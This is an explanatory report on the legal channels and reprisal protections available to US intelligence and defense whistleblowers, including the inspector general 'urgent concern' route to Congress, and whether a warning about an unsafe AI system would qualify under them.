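# Legal channels and reprisal protection for US intelligence and defense whistleblowers, and whether they could carry an AI safety warning

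## Classified work, inspectors general and the laws on reporting wrongdoing

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing in the organization they work for. Most federal employees in the United States may report it to the press, Congress or an official investigator, and they can seek legal redress if a manager punishes them for it. People who do classified work, however, may pass secret information only to certain officials and certain members of Congress, and most of them cannot ask a court to reverse a punishment. Someone who gives classified documents to a reporter risks prison. The rules on lawful reporting developed piecemeal from 1998 onward, and they depend on where a person works, who employs them and whom they tell.

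US defense and intelligence agencies now use advanced AI models in classified work, where an engineer who notices a dangerous fault cannot freely publish it. Congress wrote the whistleblower laws for older kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud, abuse of authority and lying to Congress. It is unclear whether a warning about an unsafe AI system would qualify under them or reach anyone able to act on it.

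### Secrets and who may see them

Officials classify information when they judge that its release would harm national security. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, set three levels based on the expected harm: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Information about nuclear weapons design falls under separate rules in the Atomic Energy Act.

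A security clearance is the government's finding that a person may receive classified information up to a given level. Investigators look into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and agency staff then decide. Someone who loses a clearance usually loses any job that requires one, so an agency can end a person's career without formally firing them.

To see classified information, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a "need to know", meaning that whoever controls the information has decided that the person's official duties require it. Two engineers with Top Secret clearances can therefore work in neighboring offices without knowing what the other is working on. The rule also applies to anyone a whistleblower might tell, so a trusted colleague or a private lawyer may have no right to hear the details. Members of Congress have long disputed how far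 the executive branch may apply the rule to them. In *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998* (1998), which set out the case for the first law in this field, the House Intelligence Committee used the same phrase to argue that Congress has a "need to know" of wrongdoing in the executive branch.

Some projects restrict access further. A special access program is a classified program whose managers keep a list of the people allowed to know about it, and a high clearance and a relevant job do not automatically put someone on it. The Defense Department briefs only a small number of lawmakers and congressional staff on these programs, and only a few committee leaders on the most closely held ones. Intelligence agencies use a similar system of compartments for information about their sources and methods.

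### The people and the agencies

Civil servants, members of the armed forces and employees of private contractors all do classified work, often in the same room. As later sections explain, the law treats these groups differently, and how it treats a person can depend more on who employs them than on what they saw.

The intelligence community consists of the 18 agencies and offices that the National Security Act defines as intelligence elements. Two of them, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, are not part of any department. The Director of National Intelligence oversees the community, and the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton to the post on a party-line vote in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence* (2026). Nine elements belong to the Defense Department: the National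 Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office (which runs spy satellites), and the intelligence arms of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force. The other seven, including the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), are parts of the departments of Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury.

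Much classified work happens outside the 18 intelligence elements. Military laboratories and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency develop secret weapons and software. Contractors run the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia for the Energy Department. Someone who tests an AI targeting system in a special access program may hold a Top Secret clearance for decades without working for an intelligence element. Many of the laws below do not apply to that person.

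The Defense Department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, so recent documents use both names. The House voted in July 2026 to write the new name into law (AP, *House votes for Department of War renaming*, 2026), but lawmakers dropped the provision from the annual defense bill that December (Political Wire, *Congress Rejects Trump’s ‘Department of War’ Rebrand*, 2026).

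### Inspectors general and congressional committees

An inspector general is an official inside an agency who audits it, investigates complaints and reports to both the agency head and Congress. Congress created the first large group of these offices in the Inspector General Act of 1978. A complainant with secret evidence can hand it over without taking it outside the government, because the inspector general's staff hold clearances and work in secure rooms. Inspectors general can make recommendations but cannot enforce them. Those whom the President appoints also face some risk of being fired. Newhouse (2026), in *Who watches the watchdogs?*, reported that President Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general.

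An intelligence employee may have several inspectors general to choose from. The government's guidance page *I am an Intelligence Community employee* lists twelve offices that take retaliation complaints from these employees. The NSA, for instance, has its own inspector general, and the Defense Department has one with authority over the whole department. The Intelligence Community Inspector General, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, has authority across all intelligence elements.

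Congress divides its oversight by subject. The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee intelligence activities. The armed services committees oversee the military, including most of its secret weapons programs, and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work. The appropriations committees decide how much money all of these receive, largely through their defense subcommittees. The final text of the annual defense bill, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is organized the same way, with one division for the Defense Department, another for Energy's national security programs and a third for the intelligence agencies.

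Congress designed the special reporting route for intelligence staff to end at the intelligence committees, but the armed services committees do most of the oversight of secret weapons projects outside the intelligence community. An intelligence employee can therefore follow the law and still bring a complaint about such a project to legislators who have little say over it.

### Channels and protections

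Much of the confusion about these laws comes from conflating channels with protections. A channel is a lawful way to pass on information, and a protection is a remedy for someone whose employer punishes them for doing so. A person can have either without the other.

Under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers most of the civil service, an employee who suffers reprisal can bring a claim before the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent tribunal for federal workers. The board can put the employee back in the position they would have held without the reprisal, award back pay and order compensation for foreseeable losses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Whistleblower Protections* (2014). An employee who loses there can appeal to a federal court.

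Intelligence staff got their own statute nine years later, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. It lets employees and contractors send a serious complaint about an intelligence activity, which the statute calls an "urgent concern", through an inspector general to the intelligence committees. Despite its name, the act does not expressly forbid reprisal and offers no remedy for it. An employee who suffers reprisal for using the channel may use it again to tell the committees.

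Members and staff of the House Intelligence Committee asked intelligence officers what they wanted, and found that officers feared reprisal and were reluctant to "break ranks" by going outside their agencies. The committee heard that they would not come forward without a mechanism that ran through their own agencies, kept the secrets safe and protected them from professional harm, both official and unofficial. The 1998 Act largely met the first two conditions. For the third, protection from harm, the committee relied on its own authority. It made reprisal an urgent concern in its own right, which obliges an agency head to send a credible report of it to Congress, and declared that it would not tolerate such acts. This deterrent is political, so its strength depends on who sits on the committee.

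Official guidance can obscure the gap. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Making Lawful Disclosures*, the 1998 Act gives employees the means to report to Congress "without suffering reprisal", but the Act itself contains no remedy for reprisal. Later measures partly fill the gap.

Edward Snowden's case shows how the difference can matter. Snowden worked at the NSA for a contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, and in 2013 he leaked classified documents to journalists, saying that the official channels did not protect contractors. DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, a legislative history for the Congressional Research Service, notes that the 1998 channel was always open to contractors, but Congress gave them no specific protection against reprisal until January 2018. So Snowden had a lawful way to report and good reason to doubt that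 it was safe. No one knows whether he would have used it with better protection.

By contrast, a separate military statute forbids reprisal against service members for communicating with any member of Congress or an inspector general. But as DeVine observes, the statute sets out no procedure for keeping classified information secure in those communications, and the 1998 Act does not cover service members. They must look elsewhere for instructions on how to report classified information securely.

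### Why the 1989 Act leaves out intelligence employees

The exclusion dates from the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, in which Congress first protected federal whistleblowers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Whistleblowers* (2005), that law left out the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and any other unit that the President determined was principally engaged in intelligence or counterintelligence. It dealt with the FBI in a separate section. The 1989 Act kept the exception, and the list has since grown to include the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office.

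The Senate committee that reported the 1978 bill cited secrecy as its reason for excluding intelligence agencies. It did not mean to protect people who disclosed classified information, and it pointed to an earlier law on guarding intelligence sources and methods. But worry about leaks cannot explain the exclusion, because the 1978 Act already withheld protection, in every agency it covered, from anyone who made classified information public. The Act did protect employees of those agencies who took the same information to an inspector general or to the Special Counsel, the independent official who investigates reprisal in the civil service. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *House Report 115-342* (2017) describes this as a dual system. Under it, a civil servant at the Energy Department could report a classified abuse to an inspector general and have a remedy for reprisal,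 while a CIA officer who did the same had none under that Act.

The CIA's papers suggest that it also wanted to keep outsiders away from its personnel system. CIA's *The Civil Service Reform Bill* (1978), a memorandum dated June 13, records that agency lawyers met Senate staff the day before to go over changes that would "completely exempt" the agency. CIA's undated *Letter to Honorable Alan K. Campbell*, addressed to the government's personnel chief, objects to a plan to let an outside body check the agency's compliance with personnel rules. It argues that such checks would conflict with the Director's legal duty to protect sources and methods, and it counts the agency's organization and personnel matters among the things the Director had to keep secret. On that view, outside review was itself the problem, regardless of what an employee had disclosed or to whom.

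Critics such as David Colapinto, general counsel of the National Whistleblowers Center, an advocacy group, have a good reply. In *Summary of Testimony of David K. Colapinto* (2009), he asked Congress to give intelligence employees full access to courts and juries, and noted that they already had similar rights under the civil rights statutes. If a judge can hear a CIA officer's discrimination claim, employment at the CIA is not in itself too secret for a courtroom. This argument fits an earlier finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Intelligence Agencies* (1996) reports that equal opportunity practices at the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency resembled those elsewhere in government, while practices on dismissal and other adverse actions varied by agency and type of employee.

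The comparison with discrimination cases is limited, because those can often proceed without any discussion of secret operations. A reprisal case usually depends on whether the employee reasonably believed that some activity was wrongful, so if the activity is secret, the tribunal has to hear about it. That is a reason to hold closed hearings before cleared judges at least as much as it is a reason to deny a hearing.

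Coverage under the 1989 Act depends on a worker's agency, not their clearance. DeVine describes the Act as covering only people outside the intelligence community "who work in an unclassified environment". That is too narrow, because the text that the House committee reprinted in 2017 has no such condition. According to the guidance page for complainants, which is more accurate, the Special Counsel may have jurisdiction over cases brought by staff at Defense, Energy and four other departments if they do not work on an intelligence matter. A civilian Defense Department engineer on a secret AI weapons project may therefore have stronger rights than someone at the NSA testing the same model.

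### What Congress and the President have added since 1998

The gap left by the 1989 Act has narrowed in stages, which DeVine traces up to 2024. The table lists each stage. The last row gives the act's fiscal year, though President Biden signed it in December 2022.

| Year | Measure | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act | A channel through inspectors general to the intelligence committees, without a remedy for reprisal |
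| 2010 | Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010 | The Intelligence Community Inspector General, and a general ban on reprisal for reports to that office |
| 2012 | Presidential Policy Directive 19 | The first specific ban on reprisal through job and clearance decisions |
| 2014 | Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2014, Title VI | A basis in statute for protections that had rested on the directive |
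| 2018 | FISA Amendments Reauthorization Act of 2017, section 110 | Specific protection for contractor employees |
| 2022 | Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022 | Sole authority for inspectors general to decide what is an urgent concern |
| 2023 | Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023 | A wider definition of urgent concern, which no longer has to involve classified information |

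Some guidance does not reflect these changes. *Making Lawful Disclosures* gives the older definition of an urgent concern, which requires the activity to involve classified information. A reader who relied on it might drop a complaint that the current statute allows.

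## The "urgent concern" route from an inspector general to Congress

The route that Congress created in 1998 is only for complaints that qualify as an "urgent concern." According to DeVine, three statutes now provide this route: one for the CIA's inspector general, one for the Intelligence Community Inspector General, and one for the inspectors general of the Defense Department, the Justice Department and other agencies. Their wording is similar but not identical, and Congress has changed it several times since 2022.

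### What counts as an urgent concern

PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* reproduces the statute for that office as it stood in April 2026. Under it, an urgent concern is any of the following:

- A "serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or Executive order, or deficiency" in how the federal government funds, administers or operates an intelligence activity. The matter must bear on national security, and a mere "difference of opinion" about public policy does not count.
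- A false statement to Congress, or a willful withholding from Congress, on a material fact about the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity.
- Reprisal, or a threat of it, against an employee for reporting an urgent concern by this route.

An "urgent concern" does not have to be pressing, and a serious fault that has gone on for ten years qualifies. It also does not have to involve a broken law, because the terms "problem" and "deficiency" are broad enough to cover bad equipment and bad management.

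The phrase "intelligence activity" excludes the most complaints, and the statute does not define it. It refers to what the government is doing, regardless of which agency does it, so secret collection by another department may qualify while a parking dispute at the CIA does not. In 2019 the Justice Department relied on this phrase when it advised that a complaint about the President's dealings with a foreign leader was not an urgent concern (discussed in a later section).

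Excluding policy disagreements keeps people from using the route to reargue decisions made by elected officials and their appointees. An analyst who thinks the United States should not spy on an ally has a difference of opinion, but an analyst who finds that officers spied on the ally without the required approvals has found a violation. The distinction is harder to draw when a program is lawful and properly approved but an engineer believes it is dangerously unreliable. The engineer can call that a deficiency, and a manager can reply that how much risk to accept is a policy choice. Warnings about AI systems often take this form, and a later section tests them against the wording.

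In ordinary legal usage, a material fact is one that could affect a decision. The word "willful" applies only to withholding, so on a literal reading a false statement to Congress counts as an urgent concern even if the official who made it believed it.

The provision on reprisal refers to a ban on reprisal in another paragraph of the same statute, but Congress renumbered that paragraph in December 2024 without correcting the reference. Read literally, the reference now points to rules on handing classified information to the inspector general. Readers will probably treat this as a clerical error. The provision also covers only punishment for reporting an urgent concern, so if the original complaint did not qualify, punishment for making it does not qualify either.

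### The two changes of 2022

Until December 2022, a complaint to the Intelligence Community Inspector General about a serious problem also had to concern an activity that involved classified information and fell within the responsibility and authority of the Director of National Intelligence. The intelligence act for fiscal year 2023, which became law that month, removed both conditions, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*. People can now use the route to report an abusive but unclassified intelligence program, or a serious problem in an intelligence activity that the Director does not control.

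The definition still covers only intelligence activities, so DeVine overstates its scope in describing it as covering activities important to national security generally. A serious fault in a secret missile program, for example, may fall outside the definition even though the program is a matter of national security.

For the other inspectors general, the printed section of the U.S. Code still has the old wording, which requires classified information. Congress reorganized the inspector general laws in December 2022 using the text as of October 2021, so the new section left out amendments made in between. Those amendments appear in a note beneath the section. The Defense Department inspector general's guidance, DoD OIG's *Classified Complaints*, uses the amended definition, and complainants should too.

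The other important change came earlier, in March 2022, when Congress gave inspectors general "sole authority" within the executive branch to determine whether a complaint is an urgent concern. Until then it was uncertain whether an agency head or the Justice Department could overrule an inspector general's finding that a complaint was urgent. The amendment established that they cannot. It also made a refusal harder to challenge, because no other executive branch official may now decide that a complaint is urgent after the inspector general has decided it is not.

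### Who may file, and how

Employees of the 18 intelligence elements, people assigned to an element, and employees of intelligence community contractors may file with the Intelligence Community Inspector General. Staff and contractors of the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office may also file with the Defense Department's inspector general or their own agency's, and FBI staff may also file with the Justice Department's. The Defense Department's list of eligible agencies does not include the military services' intelligence arms, so a civilian in Army intelligence would do best to file with the Intelligence Community Inspector General.

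Since December 2024, former employees have also been able to file if the complaint relates to their time in the job. The legislation that made this change also treats a disclosure to the inspector general as authorized when it comes from someone who learned of wrongdoing in a program they had no clearance or authority to know about, provided they follow the security rules when making it. It does not exempt them from the rules on storing or removing documents, so someone who takes classified papers home to prepare a complaint is still at risk.

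A complaint must be in writing, but the inspector general has to help the complainant write it or, if necessary, write down what the complainant says. A classified complaint cannot go through an ordinary website. DoD OIG directs complainants to one secure network for Secret material and another for Top Secret. Top Secret papers can instead go by courier, but the complainant has to arrange this with their own security office, which is awkward for anyone who does not want colleagues to know.

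### The clock

Time limits in the table are in calendar days. The seven-day limit in the first row applies where one office receives complaints on behalf of another, as in the route through the Defense Department.

| Step | Who must act | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the complaint to the responsible inspector general | An official who receives it as that inspector general's designee | 7 days from receipt |
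| Decide whether the complaint appears credible | The inspector general | 14 days after the complainant confirms an intention to report to Congress |
| Forward it to the intelligence committees | The Director of National Intelligence or other agency head | 7 days from receipt |
| Tell the complainant about each action | The inspector general | 3 days after the action |
| Explain how to contact the committees securely, if the complainant asks to go directly | The Director or other agency head, through the inspector general | None |

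Until December 2024, the 14 days began when the inspector general received the complaint. They now begin when the complainant confirms that they intend to tell Congress. The statute sets no deadline for asking about that intention, so a complainant can avoid delay by stating it in the complaint. A credible complaint should then reach the committees within 21 days of that confirmation.

The inspector general has fourteen days to decide whether the complaint "appears credible". The statute does not require a full investigation, and fourteen days would be too short for one. The agency head who receives the complaint may add comments but must forward it to Congress.

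Sometimes the complaint is about the agency head. Under the statute for the Defense Department's and other inspectors general, an agency head who sees a conflict of interest returns the complaint to the inspector general. The inspector general then sends it to the Director of National Intelligence and, if the agency is part of the Defense Department, to the Secretary of Defense. Each recipient must forward it within seven days. This procedure is weak because the conflicted official decides whether to use it. The statute for the Intelligence Community Inspector General has no such procedure, so a complaint about the Director of National Intelligence goes to the Director.

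While they wait, complainants may tell any member or staff member of the intelligence committees that they have filed a complaint and when. This provision does not allow them to pass on the contents, but a committee that knows a complaint exists can ask what happened to it.

Congress barred courts from reviewing what an agency head or inspector general does under these procedures, so a complainant cannot ask a judge to find a complaint credible or to order the Director to forward it. Enforcement depends on the committees and on the inspector general, who can report a dispute with the Director to them.

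### Going to the committees directly

If the inspector general does not find a complaint credible, or does not transmit it accurately, the statute lets the complainant contact one or both intelligence committees directly.

Before contacting the committees, the complainant must send the agency head, through the inspector general, a statement of the complaint and notice of the planned contact. The complainant must then obtain and follow the head's security guidance on how to contact the committees without exposing classified information.

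Requiring this guidance makes sense because a complainant may not know which committee staff hold the right clearances or where they can discuss a compartmented program. But the law lets the complainant contact the committees "only if" they obtain the guidance, and it sets no deadline for the agency head to provide it. An agency head can therefore block a complaint by doing nothing. This problem is at the center of a dispute that became public after 2025, which a later section describes.

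The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) recommends a bill that would require inspectors general to give the guidance within seven days of learning that a whistleblower intends to contact the committees. Under existing law they only relay what the agency head decides, so the change would help most if it let them write the guidance themselves.

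### If the inspector general finds the complaint not urgent

The statute expressly provides for complaints that do not appear credible, but it has no equivalent provision for complaints that fall outside the definition of an urgent concern. Two official accounts conflict on what happens to those complaints.

DeVine, writing for Congress's research service, concludes that the complainant may still inform the committees. He relies on the findings that Congress enacted with the 1998 Act. In them, Congress asserted that it needs to know of "allegations of wrongdoing" in the executive branch, without limiting this to urgent ones, and said it wanted to encourage employees to come forward.

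The office of the Intelligence Community Inspector General (IC OIG) takes the opposite view. A flow chart in its *Semiannual Report* (2026) begins with whether the complaint meets the statutory definition. If it does not, the process under the Act ends, and the office considers other kinds of oversight. In the chart, the complainant may go to the committees anyway only if the complaint meets the definition but is then judged not credible.

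The chart has some basis in the statute, which allows complaints "with respect to an urgent concern" and gives the right of direct contact to people who file under that provision. Since 2022, the inspector general has had sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. An inspector general who decides that a complaint doesn't qualify can argue that the whole procedure, including direct contact, never applied.

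However, the provision on direct contact does not mention urgency. It applies when the inspector general does not find a complaint credible or "does not transmit" it to the Director "in accurate form". An inspector general who decides that a complaint does not meet the definition of an urgent concern transmits nothing. DeVine takes the provision to cover complaints that the inspector general does not report at all, which is a natural reading. The provision's purpose also supports this reading, because Congress let complainants go around an inspector general who might be wrong, and an inspector general can be as wrong about urgency as about credibility. The "sole authority" of 2022 applies only within the executive branch, so it need not limit what Congress may hear.

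The statute could be read even more broadly, as requiring the inspector general to send every complaint to the Director, though neither DeVine nor IC OIG reads it that way. It requires the inspector general to send notice of the credibility determination, together with the complaint, and does not limit this to favorable determinations. The Director must then forward whatever the inspector general sends to the committees. But if every complaint reached the committees, complainants would hardly need a right to go there themselves.

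DeVine's view fits the text and the purpose better than the chart does, but it is uncertain because congressional findings show what Congress wanted and do not by themselves give anyone a right. The chart's reading may well prevail in practice, because a complainant needs security guidance from the Director and must request it through the same inspector general's office that regards the matter as closed. Judicial review is barred, so the complainant has no direct way to have a court decide which reading is right.

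A rejected complainant still has the right to tell the committees that they filed and when, because that right covers anyone who has complained to the inspector general under any part of the statute. If the committee's leaders then request an investigation and the inspector general conducts one, the Director must send them the findings.

### How often people have used the route

In *Intelligence Whistleblower Law Has Been Used Infrequently*, Steven Aftergood (2014) of the Federation of American Scientists reported that a 2009 government review had counted ten complaints under the law since January 1999. The inspectors general of the CIA and the Defense Department received four each, and those of the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence received one each. They found three complaints urgent and credible and notified Congress of all three. They rejected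 six as not credible, and the published passages do not account for the remaining one. Three of the ten included allegations of reprisal, but investigators found no evidence to support any of them. The inspectors general did not consider any complaint fraudulent or made in bad faith.

Ten is very few for a workforce of that size. Aftergood noted that the intelligence community's hotline received 70 contacts from its own personnel in one six-month period, while the Defense Department's received more than 15,000 in another. He cautioned that the Defense Department is roughly ten times larger, but that explains only a small part of the difference. The count alone cannot show whether use was low because there was little serious wrongdoing, because people settled problems informally, or because they were afraid.

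Use has since risen from a very low base. IC OIG alone received seven urgent-concern complaints between October 2025 and March 2026, while its hotline opened 318 complaints of all kinds. None of the seven went to Congress. The office found three not urgent and two ineligible, one complainant withdrew, and one case remained open.

In one of the three complaints that the inspector general found not urgent, the complainant alleged that an agency's equal opportunity office had mishandled a discrimination complaint and leaked protected information, which then affected the complainant's performance record. The inspector general treated this as an individual employment grievance with no link to an intelligence activity, and told the complainant about other remedies.

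The other two are more troubling. Both alleged breaches of Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs intelligence activities and restricts spying on Americans. In one, a former employee had allegedly told a subordinate to collect intelligence on people whom the order protects. The inspector general gave five reasons for finding the matter not urgent:

- No collection took place, according to the complainant and witnesses.
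- The alleged instruction may have been part of a discussion and not an order.
- Witnesses contradicted the complainant's account.
- The agency concerned had no records that supported it.
- There was no evidence that the conversation had happened.

The absence of any collection and the possibility that the matter was only talk both bear on how serious it was. The remaining reasons concern whether to believe the complainant.

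The other complaint accused employees of an intelligence agency of using their authority arbitrarily. The inspector general objected that the complainant had no firsthand knowledge of the employees' intent, was mostly speculating about it, and had no supporting documents or witnesses. These, too, are mainly doubts about the evidence, and the statute does not require firsthand knowledge or documents. After the 14 days, the office received further evidence and said it might look into the matter under its broader powers.

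According to IC OIG's own chart, a complainant may still go to the committees if the inspector general finds such a complaint not credible, but not if the inspector general finds it not urgent. The office's summary table classifies all three cases as both not urgent and not apparently credible. Under the statute's wording, a complainant may go to the committees whenever the inspector general does not find the complaint credible. Yet the table lists these cases as needing no further action under the Act, and the accounts of them do not mention an offer of security guidance.

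The office also has trouble collecting evidence in two weeks. It reported substantive delays in obtaining information from intelligence agencies and their inspectors general, and warned that these could affect urgent-concern cases. It lacks direct technical access to most records outside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and must often request them through staff who may be close to the subjects of the complaint or work for them. A complaint can therefore look unsupported after 14 days because the records have not arrived.

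The complainant who withdrew had alleged abuse of authority and misuse of intelligence functions. The Act's urgent-concern process is only for complainants who intend to report to Congress. This one no longer did, so the office ended the process but kept the allegations under review.

The two ineligible complainants lacked what the office calls standing, meaning that the Act did not entitle them to use the route. One was a former intelligence employee who said that an officer had wrongly refused to convene an External Review Panel, which can reexamine a rejected reprisal claim. The office did not explain why this person lacked standing. Former employees can qualify only for matters connected with their employment, and the refusal may have come after it ended. IC OIG handles requests for these panels, so it was ruling on a complaint about its own program. The statute provides no alternative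 route when an inspector general has a conflict of interest. The office reviewed the panel process internally and moved responsibility for it to its lawyers.

The other ineligible complainant accused a defense contractor of using Top Secret information to make supposedly unclassified reports, which it sold to foreign militaries as "open-source intelligence". The allegation concerned the misuse of intelligence, but the complainant's employer was neither an intelligence element nor a contractor to one, so the office did not decide whether the concern was urgent. It referred the matter to the Defense Department's inspector general and two federal law enforcement agencies. The Act sets no deadline for telling Congress about such a referral. An engineer on a secret weapons project outside the intelligence community could also be turned away because of who their employer is.

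## Telling Congress directly: who may receive classified information

The inspector general route grew out of a dispute over whether an employee with a clearance may take classified evidence of wrongdoing straight to Congress. The executive branch holds that the employee first needs permission. Congress has rejected that view, and no court has resolved the question. An employee who skips the inspector general therefore takes a legal risk, even where a statute forbids reprisal for talking to Congress.

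The risk is much smaller if the evidence is unclassified. The House Intelligence Committee saw hardly any constitutional question in whether an employee must "ask the boss" before bringing it unclassified evidence.

### The executive branch's argument

In 1996 Richard Nuccio, a State Department official, faced the loss of his access to compartmented intelligence after he allegedly made unauthorized disclosures to a member of the House Intelligence Committee. A panel reviewing his case asked the Justice Department whether employees may decide for themselves to tell Congress classified information. The department's answer is in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Access to Classified Information* (1996), an opinion from the office that interprets the law for the executive branch. A fuller version is in the Department of Justice's *Whistleblower Protections for Classified Disclosures* (1998), which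 is testimony that Randolph Moss, a senior lawyer in that office, gave to the House committee. The argument runs as follows:

1. The Constitution makes the President Commander in Chief, head of the executive branch and the nation's representative in foreign affairs.
2. Those roles give the President "ultimate and unimpeded authority" over who receives national security information, with no exception for Congress.
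3. The President exercises this authority through officials who answer to him, so one of them must approve each disclosure to Congress.
4. An employee who tells a member of Congress without approval takes that decision away from the President.
5. Congress therefore cannot give employees a right to do so, and lawyers should not read existing statutes as if it had.

The Lloyd-La Follette Act bars interference with the right of federal employees to "furnish information to either House of Congress" or to a committee or member, and it has no exception for classified information. The Office of Legal Counsel nevertheless concluded that the act gives employees no right to pass on such information, because a statute that did so would be unconstitutional.

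Members of Congress do not go through the clearance process, because the executive branch presumes elected members to be trustworthy, but they must still have a "need to know" classified information. The office also considered whether an employee may decide that a member has that need, and answered "most assuredly 'no.'" Agencies make that decision through established channels, and the office knew of no agency that left it to ordinary employees.

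To support its position, the Department of Justice cited events from George Washington's presidency. In 1792 the House asked him for papers on a failed military expedition, and his cabinet, including Thomas Jefferson and Alexander Hamilton, advised him to refuse any whose disclosure would injure the public. He eventually gave the House everything it had asked for, but two years later he withheld parts of some diplomatic correspondence from the Senate. The department also relied on *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 case about security clearances that a later section explains, in which the Supreme Court traced the President's control over national security information to the Constitution.

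These precedents are good evidence that a President may sometimes refuse a request from Congress. None involved an employee who volunteered evidence of wrongdoing that superiors had kept from Congress, and *Egan* concerned the powers of a personnel board. The claim that employees must always ask first therefore rests mostly on the department's reasoning about the chain of command.

That reasoning has some force. If every cleared employee could decide what to tell Congress, a President could not reliably limit knowledge of even the most sensitive operation to a small group. The department pointed out that Congress accepts such limits. Under the National Security Act, the President may restrict notice of the most sensitive covert actions to the Gang of Eight (the party leaders of both houses and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee).

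Government lawyers also gave the House committee practical examples. The CIA's general counsel said that if the FBI were investigating a CIA employee for espionage, a disclosure to the committees might inadvertently alert the suspect. A State Department lawyer recalled Henry Kissinger's secret talks with China, which a leak could have wrecked. The committee found these examples compelling reasons for care. They support delaying a disclosure or limiting its audience more strongly than they support requiring permission from the agency the employee is accusing.

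### Congress's answer

In March 1998 the Senate voted 93 to 1 for S. 1668, a bill that would have required the President to inform employees that they could lawfully give Congress classified evidence of misconduct. The administration called the bill unconstitutional and threatened to veto it. The House bill that became the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act instead sent complaints through inspectors general.

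The Justice Department accepted the House bill as introduced because it let an agency head block a complaint "in the exceptional case" if the agency head gave the intelligence committees a reason. The House committee then deleted that clause. Its chairman, Porter Goss, had concluded that acknowledging such a power in a statute could undermine the prerogatives of Congress. Current law also lacks the clause, so the department's 1998 testimony is not an endorsement of it.

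In the findings of the 1998 Act, Congress stated that it is a coequal branch, that the Constitution empowers it to check the executive, and that "in that capacity" it has a "need to know" of alleged wrongdoing in the executive branch. On this view, Congress's need comes from the Constitution and does not depend on an official's approval. The committee's bill also declared that "no basis in law exists" for requiring employees to get authorization before giving the intelligence committees classified information about wrongdoing in the intelligence community.

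Louis Fisher, a separation of powers specialist at the Congressional Research Service, gave the committee a constitutional argument for this position. He testified that the framers gave the Commander in Chief no independent power except to repel sudden attacks, and that they also meant the title to keep the military under civilian control. He found no evidence that they intended the title to deny Congress the information it needs to learn of agency wrongdoing. Fisher also argued that the President's duty as chief executive is to see that the laws are faithfully executed, including laws that keep him out of some executive branch operations.

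The committee also had evidence from practice. The CIA's secrecy agreement assured employees that it did not stop them from reporting activities they considered unlawful or improper "directly to" the intelligence committees, as long as they followed the rules on secure handling. The committee said that until 1996 managers might discourage direct approaches but, as far as it knew, did not punish them. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Constitution had always required permission. The executive branch could reply that tolerating a practice does not create a right to it, and that the rules on secure handling include the "need to know" rule.

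However, Congress did not turn its position into a clear right. The 1998 Act makes direct contact depend on the agency head's security guidance. The committee called approaches outside any authorized process "end runs". It neither authorized nor banned them, and hoped the executive branch would go back to quietly tolerating them.

### What the courts have left open

The courts came close to deciding the question in a lawsuit over secrecy agreements. Congress had barred spending money to enforce agreements that obstructed employees' communications with its members. In 1988 a federal district court held that provision unconstitutional for interfering with the President's powers. The Supreme Court vacated the ruling in 1989, in *American Foreign Service Association v. Garfinkel*, after part of the case had become moot. It told the lower court not to rule on the relative powers of the two branches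 unless this was "imperative". In 1990 the district court dismissed the case based on its reading of the statute and did not decide the constitutional issue.

No court has settled whether Congress may authorize employees to give its members classified information without permission, or whether the President may punish an employee who relies on such a law. The executive branch has kept its position. A later Office of Legal Counsel opinion, *Authority of Agency Officials to Prohibit Employees From Providing Information to Congress*, treats the arguments of the 1990s as longstanding. According to the Law Library of Congress' *Congressional Access to National Security* (2009), a Justice Department official told Congress in 2009 that the executive must be able to control national security information "where necessary".

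### Whom the reprisal statutes cover

Congress has been more successful at forbidding reprisal than at settling who may speak. The table compares the three main statutes, and later sections explain the remedies.

| Who makes the disclosure | Protected recipients in Congress | Treatment of classified information |
|---|---|---|
| Employees and contractors of the main intelligence agencies, except the FBI (50 U.S.C. 3234) | The two intelligence committees and their members | The disclosure must be "lawful" |
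| Members of the armed forces (10 U.S.C. 1034) | Any member of Congress | The communication must not be "unlawful" |
| Civil servants outside the intelligence agencies (5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8)(C)) | Congress, including any committee | Protected if an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources or methods |

For intelligence staff, the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* (text as of May 2026) covers evidence of lawbreaking, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An employee may take this evidence to an intelligence committee or one of its members, but the list of recipients leaves out the armed services committees and the employee's own representative.

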